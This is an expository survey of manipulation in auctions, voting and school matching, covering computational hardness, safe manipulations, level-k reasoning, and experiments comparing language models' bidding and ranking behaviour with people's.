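Even if each participant has only one manipulable type, a manipulation-optimal mechanism may not exist. Othman and Sandholm construct one for two people, in which two participants of the same type get 2 between them if both manipulate and 3 or 4 if at least one fails, though a participant who fails alone gets nothing. But that mechanism treats the two people differently. If participants are interchangeable, each has a best report whatever the others do, and the designer wants to maximise total welfare, no manipulation-optimal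 mechanism exists. When everyone would be better off if the whole group failed to lie, a truthful mechanism can give them that outcome when they all report honestly.

Voting is an exception, because the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem rules out any useful voting rule that is also truthful. The designer of an election therefore gives up little by hoping that manipulation is hard, even though NP-hardness is weak protection in practice. A school board that hopes the same about the Boston rule is passing up deferred acceptance, which is truthful for students.

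### Participants who guess

A participant who cannot find her best manipulation may not tell the truth. Othman and Sandholm warn that she may instead submit her best guess at a manipulation, or something arbitrary. This makes no difference in the team example, because a manager with no preference gets a team with friends unless she names an actual team of strangers. But under the Boston rule, a student who ranks B first because of a false rumour may lose a seat at A, and the designer cannot tell her ranking from an honest one. Language models can fail at strategy in the same way, so a designer cannot assume that a model that reasons poorly will report honestly.

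Nisan and Ronen (2007), in *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms*, describe an auction in which bidders have to guess one another's bids. A faulty algorithm sells an item to the second-highest bidder at the third-highest bid. Alice values the item at $2 million, Bob at $1.7 million and Carol at $1 million. If all three bid honestly, Bob wins and pays $1 million. Alice would do better to bid just below Bob, but then Bob would want to bid below Alice, and so on. Carol may end up with the item. No bidder has a strategy that is best whatever the others do, and the result depends on what each believes about the rest.

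### Appeals in place of lies

Many auctioneers have to use imperfect algorithms to allocate items. In a combinatorial auction, bidders can bid on bundles of items, and the VCG mechanism needs the allocation with the highest total value, which is NP-hard to find. If the auctioneer keeps the VCG payment formula but uses a faster algorithm that sometimes misses this allocation, bidding honestly may no longer be a bidder's best strategy. Nisan and Ronen prove that such an auction can remain truthful only if it sometimes produces absurd results, such as withholding an item from the only bidder who wants it.

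A bidder gains from a lie, though, only if it leads the algorithm to a better allocation, because VCG payments tie her payoff to the allocation's total value, measured by her own true values and the others' reported ones. Nisan and Ronen's second chance mechanism lets her seek that improvement openly. Along with her values, each bidder submits an appeal, a program that reads everyone's reported values and suggests a different input for the algorithm. The mechanism runs the algorithm on the original reports and on each suggestion, then picks the allocation with the highest total value according to the original reports.

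Suppose a bidder values two items at $3 million together and $1 million each, and notices that the algorithm often does better if she hides her interest in single items. Without appeals, she might report zero for each item alone, which would sometimes leave her worse off. With appeals, she reports her true values and asks the mechanism to try the false ones too. The mechanism uses the result from the false values only if it is better by her true values. Her appeal runs after all the reports are in, so she doesn't need to guess what others will report.

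Nisan and Ronen call a strategy feasibly dominant if the participant knows of no situation in which another strategy would serve her better. They prove that reporting honestly, with a suitable appeal, is feasibly dominant for a bidder who studies only the auction's algorithm and whose calculations fit within the time limit on appeals. Her appeal can test any lie she would have told, so when she is honest the mechanism compares every allocation it would have compared had she lied, and at least one more.

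More computing power helps here if bidders use it to write better appeals, which produce better allocations. The guarantee weakens if a bidder can find lies that take longer to compute than the time limit allows. The auctioneer can then raise the limit, and with no limit, an honest report with the best possible appeal is a dominant strategy. If bidders can predict one another's appeals, a false report might also make those appeals work better. Appeals would be easier to predict if the same language model wrote them all. Nisan and Ronen thought short time limits would probably suffice, but had not tested the method.

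### Auctions that are hard to manipulate

Sanghvi and Parkes (2004), in *Hard-to-Manipulate VCG-Based Auctions*, start from the same problem but leave bidders with an incentive to lie. They show that finding a lie that gains even a small fixed amount is NP-hard, even for a bidder who knows all the other bids. The result holds for any fast allocation algorithm that never leaves out a bid it could still accept and never passes over a single bid worth more than its whole allocation. Any allocation algorithm can meet both conditions with a little extra work.

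The proof reduces a hard allocation problem to a bidder's problem of finding a profitable lie. Suppose the algorithm finds an allocation worth 8 when one worth 10 exists, and a new bidder wants all the items and values them at 9.9. If she bids honestly, she wins, pays 8 and gains 1.9. Sanghvi and Parkes attach an extra item to each of the original bids, so she can block any bid by outbidding it for that item. If she blocks every bid outside the better allocation, the algorithm has to accept the bids in it. The VCG formula then charges her 8 − 10, so the auction pays her 2. To know which bids to block, she must already have found the better allocation that the algorithm missed.

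If bidders become able to solve such problems, the barrier disappears but the allocation improves. In the example, the total value rises from 9.9 to 10. Sanghvi and Parkes call this property "self-correcting": a lone manipulator does the auctioneer's computing, though at the seller's expense. When several bidders lie at once, however, Nisan and Ronen point out that each lie may improve the allocation as measured by the others' reported values, while the combined result is worse, measured by everyone's true values, than if all had bid honestly.

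Sanghvi and Parkes acknowledge that their result concerns the worst case and that they simply assume a bidder who finds no profitable lie will be honest. Othman and Sandholm warn against this assumption. Sanghvi and Parkes also prove that profitable false-name reports are NP-hard to find in a VCG auction that computes the best allocation exactly. A successful manipulation of such an auction can make the allocation worse rather than correct it. In their construction, one bidder splits into several identities and takes every item from a rival who values them far more.

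### Questionnaires that hide their purpose

In these auctions, a lone manipulator using a single name at least improves the allocation. In *Complex Questionnaires*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2014) study a designer who is harmed by every successful lie. The designer wants to accept scholars interested in at least two of law, economics and history, but cannot check their answers. If the questionnaire asks about each field directly, four of the eight possible sets of answers are acceptable, so a cheat who sees no pattern in them and guesses succeeds half the time. A cheat who notices that, in the acceptable sets, a "no" to one field always goes with a "yes" to the other two succeeds every time.

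The designer can instead ask whether applicants know three particular books, each of which spans two of the fields. The acceptable answers are now yes to all three or to exactly one. A cheat who can only spot how one answer determines another is back to a one-in-two chance of passing, while one who can see how two answers determine the third always passes. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that when many kinds of applicant are acceptable, a complex enough questionnaire can reduce a cheat's chances almost to zero, but it has to suit the level of reasoning the designer expects. They write that "the principal would be helpless" against someone who fully understood which answers were acceptable.

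Their model also assumes that a cheat cannot infer from the questions what kind of person the designer is looking for. The first of the three books is *Sex and Reason*, by the law and economics scholar Richard Posner. A language model that recognised all three could answer "yes" to Posner's and "no" to the other two, as a scholar of law and economics would, without spotting any pattern in past answers.

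## What a manipulator must know about the other participants

Suppose a voter in a plurality election prefers candidate a, then b, then c, and nine other people will vote. If they give b and c four votes each and a one vote, she should vote for b, because her vote will break the tie between b and c. If they give a and b four votes each and c one vote, voting for b elects b, whereas an honest vote would have elected a. She, or a program that tries every ballot, can find the best vote for either case in seconds, but she does not know which case she is in.

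### Safe manipulations

A safe manipulation is a misreport that sometimes helps the participant and can never leave her worse off than honesty. In symbols,

u_i(f(lie, others)) ≥ u_i(f(truth, others))

for every combination of reports that the others might send, with a strict gain for at least one. Voting for b does not qualify. Bidding low in an auction where winners pay their own bids does, because an honest bidder there gains nothing even if she wins. If she values a painting at 10 and bids 9, she gains 1 when she wins and nothing when she loses, so she takes no risk even if she knows nothing about her rivals.

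Knowing how others will report can make a risky misreport safe. In the earlier Boston example, student 2 wants A, then B, then C, and considers ranking B first. If she knows that student 1, who has top priority at A, will rank A first, she knows she cannot get A. Ranking B first then guarantees her B, while an honest ranking gets her B or C depending on student 3. Knowing only student 3's ranking would not make the misreport safe, because student 1 might leave A free.

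Hartman, Segal-Halevi and Tao (2025), in *It's Not All Black and White*, turn this idea into a measure called the RAT-degree (RAT stands for "risk-avoiding truthful"). It is the smallest number of other participants whose reports a manipulator must know, in the situation most favourable to her, to have a safe manipulation. With n participants, it ranges from 0, when she needs no information, to n, when the mechanism is strategy-proof and no information would help.

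| Auction | What the winner pays | RAT-degree |
|---|---|---|
| First-price | her own bid | 0 |
| Discounted first-price | her own bid minus a fixed percentage | 1 |
| Average-price | a weighted average of her own bid and the second-highest | n − 1 |
| Second-price | the second-highest bid | n |

With a 10 percent discount, a bidder who values the painting at 10 and bids 10 gains 1 if she wins. Bidding less could lose her that profit, and bidding more would raise the price in auctions she would have won anyway, so neither is safe. But if she knows that one rival will bid 10.50, she knows that an honest bid will lose, so she can safely bid 11. If she wins, she pays 9.90, and if she loses, she is no worse off.

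In the average-price auction, suppose the top two bids count equally and she knows all but one of her rivals' bids, the highest of which is 6. She would like to bid just over 6, but if the remaining rival bids 9, she loses a painting that an honest bid would have won for 9.50. She has to know all n − 1 rival bids to safely bid below her true value. For the same bids, this auction also earns the seller more than a second-price auction.

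The RAT-degree counts the reports a manipulator must know but does not measure how hard they are to obtain. Learning n − 1 bids is hard with a thousand bidders but may be easy with three. The RAT-degree also assumes that participants refuse all risk, and many do not. A bidder who thinks her rivals will probably stay below 7 may bid 7 without knowing anything for certain, because she only has to guess well on average.

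### What small networks learned from partial information

Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2025), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, measured how much a voter can gain on average by manipulating the vote when she knows only part of what the others will do. They used small neural networks trained only for this task, not language models. They trained more than 100,000 networks of 26 sizes against eight voting methods, in elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates.

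Each network received one voter's utility for every candidate, along with one of six kinds of information about the election:

- how many voters put each candidate first
- the order of the candidates by first places, without the numbers
- the margin of victory in every head-to-head contest between two candidates
- the order of those margins by size
- only the winner of each head-to-head contest
- who would win if everyone voted honestly

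The network then picked a ranking to submit. Holliday and colleagues measured its profit as

(expected utility from the submitted ranking − expected utility from the honest ranking) / (utility of the favourite − utility of the least-liked candidate)

If a voter values three candidates at 1, 0.6 and 0, and her ballot changes the winner from the third candidate to the second, her profit is 0.6. A ballot that backfires has a negative profit. The benchmark is the profit of an ideal manipulator who sees every ballot and always submits a best response.

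Borda was easy to exploit. Networks learned to manipulate it profitably when given only the winner of each head-to-head contest, and they could be smaller than the networks that learned to exploit some other methods. This fits how people manipulate Borda, since a voter who wants to bury her favourite's strongest rival mainly has to know who that rival is.

Instant runoff resisted manipulation by networks with partial information, although an ideal manipulator gains more from it than from several of the other methods. The earlier runoff example suggests why. The voter helps p by ranking r first so that q drops out, which works only because q's supporters prefer p to r. If they preferred r to p, the same ballot would elect r, even though the first-place counts would be the same. Still, networks given only the winner of an honest election gained 30 to 40 percent as much as the ideal manipulator.

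Overall, the two least manipulable methods were Minimax, which elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest, and Split Cycle, which also uses head-to-head margins. The results depended on how Holliday and colleagues generated the voters. When they placed voters and candidates on a two-dimensional map of opinion, even the best networks could not gain by manipulating Minimax, Split Cycle or Nanson's rule. Under their two other models of voters, large enough networks gained by manipulating all eight methods, including Nanson's rule, which is NP-hard to manipulate.

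With six candidates, first-place counts, which resemble ordinary polling figures, were of little use except under plurality. The networks fell further behind the ideal manipulator as the number of candidates rose from three to six.

In every election only one voter strategised, and the method could not handle more than six candidates. A network's failure is also weak evidence about what a language model that can run code could do. Holliday and colleagues note that when the information is coarse, such as the ranking of candidates by first-place votes, a program can simulate many elections and keep those that match it. A language model could then test each possible ballot against these elections without any special training.

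### Spending effort on a rival's value

In a strategy-proof mechanism, a participant who knows her own type does not have to predict what the others will report. Larson and Sandholm, in *Strategic Deliberation and Truthful Revelation*, study participants who have to work out their type first. Their example is a delivery company bidding for an extra job. To value the job, the company compares its best routes with and without it, which can mean solving two NP-complete problems. The calculation takes time and money, so the company has to decide how much of it to do.

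Larson and Sandholm use the term strategic deliberation for spending any of this effort on working out another participant's value. One motive is to choose a better false bid, and a strategy-proof auction removes it. Another is to avoid an unnecessary calculation of one's own value, and this motive survives even in a second-price auction. Suppose the job is worth somewhere between 0 and 10 to the company, and calculating the exact figure costs 1. If the company can learn for 0.10 that a rival values the job at 12 and will bid that much, it should skip its own calculation, because it cannot win at a profit.

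They prove that no mechanism can rule out strategic deliberation in every case while meeting three other conditions:

1. The mechanism asks participants only about their values and does not do their calculations for them.
2. Participants have no reason to mislead others about the values they have calculated.
3. Each participant's actions can affect the outcome.

They suggest relaxing one of the conditions. A mechanism could help participants decide when to hold off on calculating, or could pay those who can calculate easily to do it for everyone.

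Strategy-proofness therefore removes the reason to lie but not always the reason to investigate rivals. The effect of language models depends on which calculation they make easier. A company has no need to study its rival first if a model lets it value the job with almost no effort, but it has more reason to do so if the model only makes studying the rival easier.

### Levels of reasoning

A participant who cannot look up the other reports has to predict them. The others may be making predictions too, in which case each prediction depends on another, as in the earlier auction where Alice and Bob each wanted to bid just below the other.

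Level-k models describe people who follow this chain for only a few steps. A level-0 player does not think about the others. A level-1 player chooses the best response to level-0 players, a level-2 player chooses the best response to level-1 players, and so on.

The usual test is the beauty-contest game, whose name comes from John Maynard Keynes's comparison of investing to a newspaper contest in which readers try to pick the faces that other readers will pick. Each player chooses a number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Level-0 players choose at random and average 50, so a level-k player chooses

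50 × (2/3)^k

which gives 33.3 at level 1, 22.2 at level 2 and 14.8 at level 3. The numbers approach 0, which is the equilibrium, but 0 is a good choice only if the other players reason that far. In Rosemarie Nagel's 1995 experiment, people chose 36.73 on average, according to Dolan (2026), in *Scientists reveal the alien logic of AI*. Two-thirds of that is about 24.5, so a level-2 player would have come close to winning and a perfectly logical one would have lost.

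In *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Kader and Lee (2025) had six models play the game 100 times each. Three were reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem step by step before answering. The table gives the estimated average number of reasoning steps for three versions of the game. The estimates come from a variant of the level-k model in which each player expects the other players to be a mixture of all lower levels.

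| Player | Target is 2/3 of the average | Target is 1/2 | Target is 4/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.39 | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.87 | 1.50 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 4.42 | 2.52 | 0.95 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking (reasoning) | 4.00 | 2.83 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 2.46 | 2.12 | 0.00 |
| People | 0.00 | 1.08 | 0.36 |

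Some of these estimates are imprecise. The 95 percent interval for people in the two-thirds game runs from 0 to 1.09, and the one for Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking runs from 0 to 4.23. Still, the reasoning models did better than the standard ones in most comparisons.

When the target is 4/3 of the average, good players should choose numbers that climb towards 100, but almost all the models failed to do this. Kader and Lee suggest that the models' training text mostly covers versions in which the numbers fall. If so, the high scores in the first column partly reflect familiarity with a famous game. The 11–20 game is less famous. Each player requests between 11 and 20 units of money, receives that amount, and gets 20 more for requesting exactly one less than the opponent. People averaged just over three steps in this game, more than any of the models.

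*Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 models on a wider set of 13 games. The reasoning models o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 led in most of them, but size alone did not determine a model's performance.

### Inferring how an opponent thinks

More recent models can follow the chain much further if they are told where to stop. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, Zhang and Sarkar (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Qwen 3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B against opponents at levels 0 to 9. They changed the rules of familiar games so that remembered answers would be wrong and almost every level would lead to a different move. In their version of the 11–20 game, for example, players request between 50 and 70 and earn the largest bonus for undercutting the opponent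 by 2, so the correct moves run 70, 68, 66 and so on.

Depending on the condition, the model either read a description of the opponent's level or had to infer it from 30 of the opponent's past moves. The table shows how often the four models chose exactly the right move.

| Game | Description of the opponent | 30 past moves |
|---|---|---|
| Modified 11–20 game | 49.0–91.0% | 80.5–90.5% |
| Five-player version of the 11–20 game | 41.1–86.7% | 55.0–65.6% |
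| Auction in which losers also pay their bids | 54.0–92.5% | 10.0–18.0% |
| Two players claiming shares of a fixed sum | 49.0–88.0% | 0.5–2.5% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored lowest in every game in the first condition, usually because it stopped one step short. The steps it did take were sound. In the auction, models that saw past moves were within one step of the right answer in 77.5 to 89.5 percent of trials. But a bidder who stops one step short only matches the opponent's bid, and so pays without winning.

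The second condition is closer to what a manipulator faces. In a school district, a manipulator would not be told the other families' levels of reasoning, though records of past rankings may exist. The figures in the right-hand column come from the least noisy setting, in which 30 moves are enough to identify the opponent's level reliably, so the models often failed to use information they had. A model that wrote a short program to compare the moves with each level's prediction might do much better.

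Models may also fail to update their predictions during a game. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested models from the older Qwen 2.5 family, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In one game, players repeatedly decided how much to contribute to a shared pot. People contribute less as the rounds go by, but the models' contributions stayed flat or rose at every size. Teo concludes that the models recall a fixed level of reasoning for each type of game.

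Kader and Lee, by contrast, found that the guesses of five of their six models moved close to 0 over ten rounds of the two-thirds game when the models saw each round's results. The two findings may be compatible, because a player who always guesses two-thirds of the last average will also approach 0 without learning anything about how the others think.

### Overestimating people

In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) had five models play 16 versions of the beauty contest that researchers had already run with people. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the full and mini versions of GPT-4o. Dolan reports that the models' average choices in the two-thirds game ranged from 2.80 to 22.24. All are below the 24.5 that would have won among Nagel's players. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*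 describes the models as playing "too smart" and losing because they expect people to be more logical than people actually are.

The models adjusted to their opponents, choosing numbers near 0 against visitors to a game theory conference and much higher ones against first-year undergraduates. They had more trouble with the two-player game, which requires no prediction. Two-thirds of the average of two numbers is always closer to the lower one, so a player who chooses 0 cannot lose. None of the five models explained this. In Kader and Lee's two-player test, however, o1-preview played almost exactly as a fully rational player would, so not all models of the period had this weakness.

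How much models overestimate people depends on the model and the people. In *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (October 2025), Kim had 28 models play the two-thirds game and varied the description of their opponents. For 21 of the models, the typical choice was 20 against humans and 0 against other AI models. GPT-5 chose 21.8 and 0, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose 20 and 9. Kim reads the difference as a sign of self-awareness, but a model could produce it just by associating AI with more logical play.

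A choice of 20 is slightly too low for Nagel's players. Alekseenko and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which groups of 18 students averaged 29 and groups of 18 professionals averaged 19. The winning numbers would be about 19 and 13, so a model's choice of 20 would be nearly right for the students but too high for the professionals.

*Not Yet* (Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that misjudging opponents hurts a player's results. It reports a tournament of Colonel Blotto, a game in which players divide a fixed army among several battlefields, and whoever sends more troops to a battlefield wins it. People's strategies beat those of several popular language models. Deeper reasoning helped only when it matched the level suited to the field of opponents, and players who reasoned less or more deeply than that had no clear advantage over those with primitive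 strategies.

A model advising parents under the Boston rule could make the same mistake. If it assumed other families would strategically avoid the most popular school, it might recommend ranking that school first. If those families instead ranked honestly, the child could be rejected there and lose her priority at her second choice.

People, in turn, may change their play when they face models. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), a laboratory experiment with cash prizes, found that people choose significantly lower numbers in the beauty contest against language models than against other people. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, a 2026 survey of fifteen comparisons between models and people, cites this finding. Dagaev and colleagues saw almost no such adjustment in Colonel Blotto. If the beauty-contest result carries over to real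 mechanisms, manipulators and designers will be less able to rely on records from before models took part to predict how people report afterwards.

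## How language models behave where honesty is the best strategy

A misreport in a strategy-proof mechanism is a mistake, because it never gets the participant a better outcome than the truth would and can get them a worse one.

These mistakes matter to a designer because they also affect other people. In the earlier deferred acceptance example, student 1 has the highest priority at A, her favourite school. If she hears that A is popular, gives up on it and submits the ranking B, C, A, school B rejects her in favour of student 3 and she ends up at C, her last choice. Student 2 now gets A instead of B, and student 3 gets B instead of C. In the earlier second-price auction, the bidders value the painting at 10, 7 and 4, and the seller receives 7 if everyone bids honestly. If the second bidder bids only 5, the seller receives 5. If the first bidder bids only 6, the painting goes to the second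 bidder, who values it less.

Rees-Jones (2016), in *Suboptimal Behavior in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, describes two further benefits that depend on people actually being honest. Officials can learn true preferences from the reports, and poor strategists do not lose out to good ones.

### How often people misreport

People tend to bid too much in second-price auctions. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2024) report in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* that 67 percent of bids in a 1993 experiment by Kagel and Levin were above the bidder's value, 27 percent were equal to it and 6 percent were below.

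People also misreport when the stakes are much higher. The US medical residency match assigns new doctors to hospitals using a modified form of deferred acceptance. The modifications keep it from being perfectly strategy-proof, but simulations suggest that at most nine of more than 20,000 applicants a year could gain by lying. In 2012, Rees-Jones surveyed students from 23 medical schools after they had submitted their rankings but before they knew the results. Seventeen percent said their ranking did not match their true preferences. Only 5 percent of students said they did this strategically, while 11 percent gave other reasons, often family or location. Some of those who gave other reasons may have ranked honestly but taken "preferences" to mean only academic ones.

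In *An Experimental Investigation of Preference Misrepresentation in the Residency Match*, Rees-Jones and Skowronek gave 1,714 medical students a similar task with money at stake, just after the real match, and 23 percent misreported their preferences. *Strategic Behavior in a Strategy-Proof Environment* found misreports in Israel's graduate admissions for psychology, where the same course can be offered both with and without funding. Some applicants ranked the unfunded place above the funded one, although the funding was worth thousands of euros.

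The medical students were highly educated, cared a great deal about the result and had access to official advice that honesty was best. Rees-Jones concludes that some misunderstanding may be unavoidable.

### Sealed bids and rising clocks

*Designing Simple Mechanisms* (Li, 2024) attributes part of the difficulty to the case-by-case reasoning that many strategy-proof mechanisms require. Suppose a bidder in a sealed-bid second-price auction values an item at $40 and considers bidding $50. She has to compare bidding $40 with bidding $50 for each possible highest rival bid.

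| Highest rival bid | Result of bidding $40 | Result of bidding $50 |
|---|---|---|
| $30 | wins, gains $10 | wins, gains $10 |
| $45 | loses, gains nothing | wins, loses $5 |
| $55 | loses, gains nothing | loses, gains nothing |

The honest bid does at least as well as the higher bid in every row. But a bidder who does not work through the rows may notice only that a $40 bid can leave her with nothing and a $50 bid can earn her $10.

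In an ascending clock auction, the price rises step by step, and at each step every remaining bidder either stays or leaves for good. The last remaining bidder wins and pays the price at which the final rival left. If all bidders leave at their true values, the result is the same as in an honest second-price auction, but each decision is easier because bidders never have to consider what their rivals might do. When the price is $30, a bidder who values the item at $40 gets nothing by leaving, while staying until $40 gives her either a profit or nothing. When the price reaches $41, leaving still gives her nothing, but if she stays and wins, she loses money.

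Li's definition of obvious strategy-proofness captures this difference. At any decision where honesty and a deviation first call for different actions, it requires

min u_i(honesty, others) ≥ max u_i(deviation, others)

where the minimum and the maximum each cover everything the others might do, given what participant i has seen so far. Ordinary strategy-proofness compares honesty and the deviation only against the same behaviour by the others. In the clock auction at $30, both sides of the inequality are 0. In the sealed-bid auction, the left side is 0 and the right side is at least 10, so the condition fails.

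Participants can see that honesty is safe in an obviously strategy-proof mechanism even if they don't know how it uses other people's answers. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission bought broadcast rights from television stations through a clock auction with falling prices. A station could leave and keep its rights once the offer fell below what they were worth to it. Stations did not need to check the software that set the offers, which most lacked the computing power to do.

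Such mechanisms also prevent a group from deviating together in a way that makes every member strictly better off. If a group could do this, then for the first member to deviate, some possible result of deviating would be better than some possible result of honesty, which the definition forbids. Members can still make collusion worthwhile by paying one another outside the mechanism.

People do much better in ascending clock auctions than in second-price auctions. In a 1987 experiment by Kagel and colleagues, which Li describes, subjects played the same auction format 30 times. The price equalled the second-highest value, as theory predicts, in 76 percent of the ascending auctions but in no more than 20 percent of the second-price ones.

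Obvious strategy-proofness explains only part of this advantage. *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (2026) tested a passive clock, which displays a rising price but leaves the game the same as in the sealed-bid auction, so it lacks obvious strategy-proofness. The passive clock still removed about half of the difference in bidding errors between the sealed-bid auction and a clock auction in which bidders could see rivals leave.

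### Four models in two mechanisms

In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) tested whether simpler formats also help language models. They used Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B, and aimed for 50 repetitions of each condition.

In each auction, three bidders received random values between $0 and $49. They either submitted sealed bids under the second-price rule or bid in a clock auction, where the price rose by 50 cents at a time and bidders could not see when rivals dropped out.

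In the matching task, four students ranked four schools with one seat each under deferred acceptance. The prompt stated the student's true ranking, so a model could answer honestly just by copying it. The prompt also said which schools most applicants seemed to favour, which should not have affected the ranking the model submitted.

Deferred acceptance has an obviously strategy-proof version only for some school priorities, so Zhu and colleagues chose priorities that allow one. They avoided cases where one school ranks three students in the order a, b, c and another ranks c above a, as schools A and B do in the earlier three-student example. In the obviously strategy-proof version, one student at a time says whether a particular school is her favourite among those remaining. If she says yes, she gets the seat immediately.

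| Model | Average bid minus value, sealed bid | Average bid minus value, clock | School pairs in the wrong order, full ranking | Wrong decisions, question by question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.5 | −$0.1 | 6% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.6 | −$1.2 | 8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | −$3.3 | −$0.5 | 1% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.3 | −$0.3 | 3% | 1.4% |

In the sealed-bid auction, all four models bid too low on average, and some bids missed the true value by $10 to $20. The clock auction brought every model's average closer to the true value and removed most of the very large errors. Claude's sealed bids typically missed its value by about $2, but they were only $0.50 too low on average because bids that were too high partly offset those that were too low.

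The matching results are harder to interpret. *Engineering Simplicity for LLM Agents*, a May 2026 draft by the same researchers, reported an error rate of 0 percent for all four models in the question-by-question version. The researchers measured errors by comparing each student's true ranking with the ranking implied by the student's answers. If a student got a seat after one answer, that answer implied no ranking, so the researchers counted no error.

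In the September revision, which scored each decision separately, Claude made 16 mistakes in 194 decisions. In 13 of these, it turned down the best school available. The last two columns of the table measure different things, so the experiment shows a clear benefit from the simpler format only in auctions.

### Changing the prompt

Zhu and colleagues also kept the sealed bids and full rankings but added text to the prompt. They tested the prompts about planning ahead only in matching, because a sealed-bid auction has no later rounds to plan for. The table gives averages across the four models.

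| Added text | Average bid minus value | School pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| None | −$2.67 | 4.2% |
| Lays out the possible outcomes | −$1.13 | 1.7% |
| Explains why honesty is safe | −$1.53 | 0.2% |
| Asks the model to plan for one rejection | not tested | 7.8% |
| Asks the model to plan for two rejections | not tested | 5.1% |
| Asks what the others will do | −$3.04 | 5.1% |
| Asks what the others expect the model to do | −$3.47 | 9.1% |

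The text that laid out the auction's outcomes described what happens if the bidder wins and if she loses, and explained that her bid determines whether she wins, not how much she pays. The safety explanation made the same point more briefly. The safety explanation for schools, which stated that "rejections only redirect, never eliminate", removed almost all ranking errors.

An explanation of why honesty is safe is useful only if it is true. Li notes that the residency match once told students that honesty was in their interest, even though its old algorithm did not guarantee this, and that Google made a similar mistake about its advertising auctions. A language model that relied on such a statement without checking the rules could be misled too.

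Prompts to plan ahead or think about rivals made play worse on average, though not for every model. Asking Gemma what the others expected it to do raised its ranking errors from 2.6 to 14.3 percent, while Gemini improved slightly. One prompt about rivals helped in auctions. The model was told that all bidders were rational and knew this about one another, and was then asked whether there was a strategy they would all choose, a question that comes close to giving away the answer.

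The evidence for the two helpful auction prompts is moderately strong. Both produced statistically significant improvements when Zhu and colleagues tested them as planned comparisons, but neither improvement was significant at the 5 percent level after a correction for all twenty prompts in the auction analysis.

### Bad strategy rather than honesty

Othman and Sandholm warned that weak manipulators might guess at a strategy instead of telling the truth, and the models did this. The models wrote a short plan before each bid, and Zhu and colleagues collected 14,073 plans for sealed-bid second-price auctions, with and without added text. In 7,469 of them, the model planned to bid below its value, and in only 950 did it plan to bid its true value.

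The most common plan was to bid a little below value to keep a profit margin. This makes sense when winners pay their own bids, but in a second-price auction it only risks losing a profitable purchase. GPT-4o bid much the same way whatever the payment rule. On average it bid 82 percent of its value when the winner paid the highest bid, and 88 percent when the winner paid the second- or third-highest. With three bidders, the equilibrium bids under these three rules are 67, 100 and 200 percent of value.

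By contrast, three quarters of Gemma's plans did not relate the bid to the model's value, and most of those plans described the bid as cautious or conservative. These bids were about $6 too low on average.

In the May draft, Zhu and colleagues concluded that the models' problem was more "misdirected reasoning" than an inability to reason. This fits the prompt results, since questions about rivals gave the models more to strategize about unnecessarily, while the safety explanation gave them a reason to stop. In the September revision, Zhu and colleagues are more cautious, because a written plan may not reveal how a model reached its decision. Still, the plans predicted behaviour well, and when one named an amount, the bid almost always matched it.

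Plans and bids did not always improve together. The safety explanation reduced the average size of the error from $3.20 to $1.95, yet none of the 600 plans written under it repeated its central point. A prompt to consider the worst case raised the share of plans that discussed it from 2 to 43 percent but barely changed the average error. A designer therefore needs to check the bids, even when a model explains its reasoning.

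### How models compare with human bidders

In a study last revised in September 2026, Shah and colleagues compared five models with people across seven auction formats. They reconstructed the human bids from published statistics, so the human figures are approximate. For each format, they calculated the average absolute difference between each bid and the theoretical one, as a percentage of the average theoretical bid. In second-price and clock auctions, the theoretical bid is the bidder's true value.

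The table shows the five formats in which bidders know their own values. "Related values" means the bidders' values share a component, and a dash means there were too few usable bids.

| Format | People | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | 24.8% | 27.6% | 24.1% | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| Second-price | 5.6% | 8.7% | 9.7% | 3.0% | 0.2% |
| Second-price, related values | 9.3% | 10.7% | 9.6% | 8.0% | 1.4% |
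| Clock, rivals' exits hidden, related values | 5.8% | 0.5% | – | 1.3% | – |
| Clock, rivals' exits visible, related values | 3.5% | 0.8% | 5.7% | – | – |

People, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini all did worse in first-price auctions than in second-price ones. Wherever there were enough data, they also made smaller errors in clock auctions than in sealed-bid ones. In eight of the ten pairs among these five formats, the format that was harder for people was also harder for GPT-4o. Llama-3-8B, a much smaller model, made large errors in every format and did worse in second-price auctions than in first-price ones.

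The models' errors often went in the opposite direction from people's. In ordinary second-price auctions, about 92 percent of people's dishonest bids were too high, while 81 percent of GPT-4o's errors and all of Gemini's errors were too low. Claude, like people, mostly bid too high. Models like these may therefore help a designer predict which of two formats people will find harder, but not whether people will overpay.

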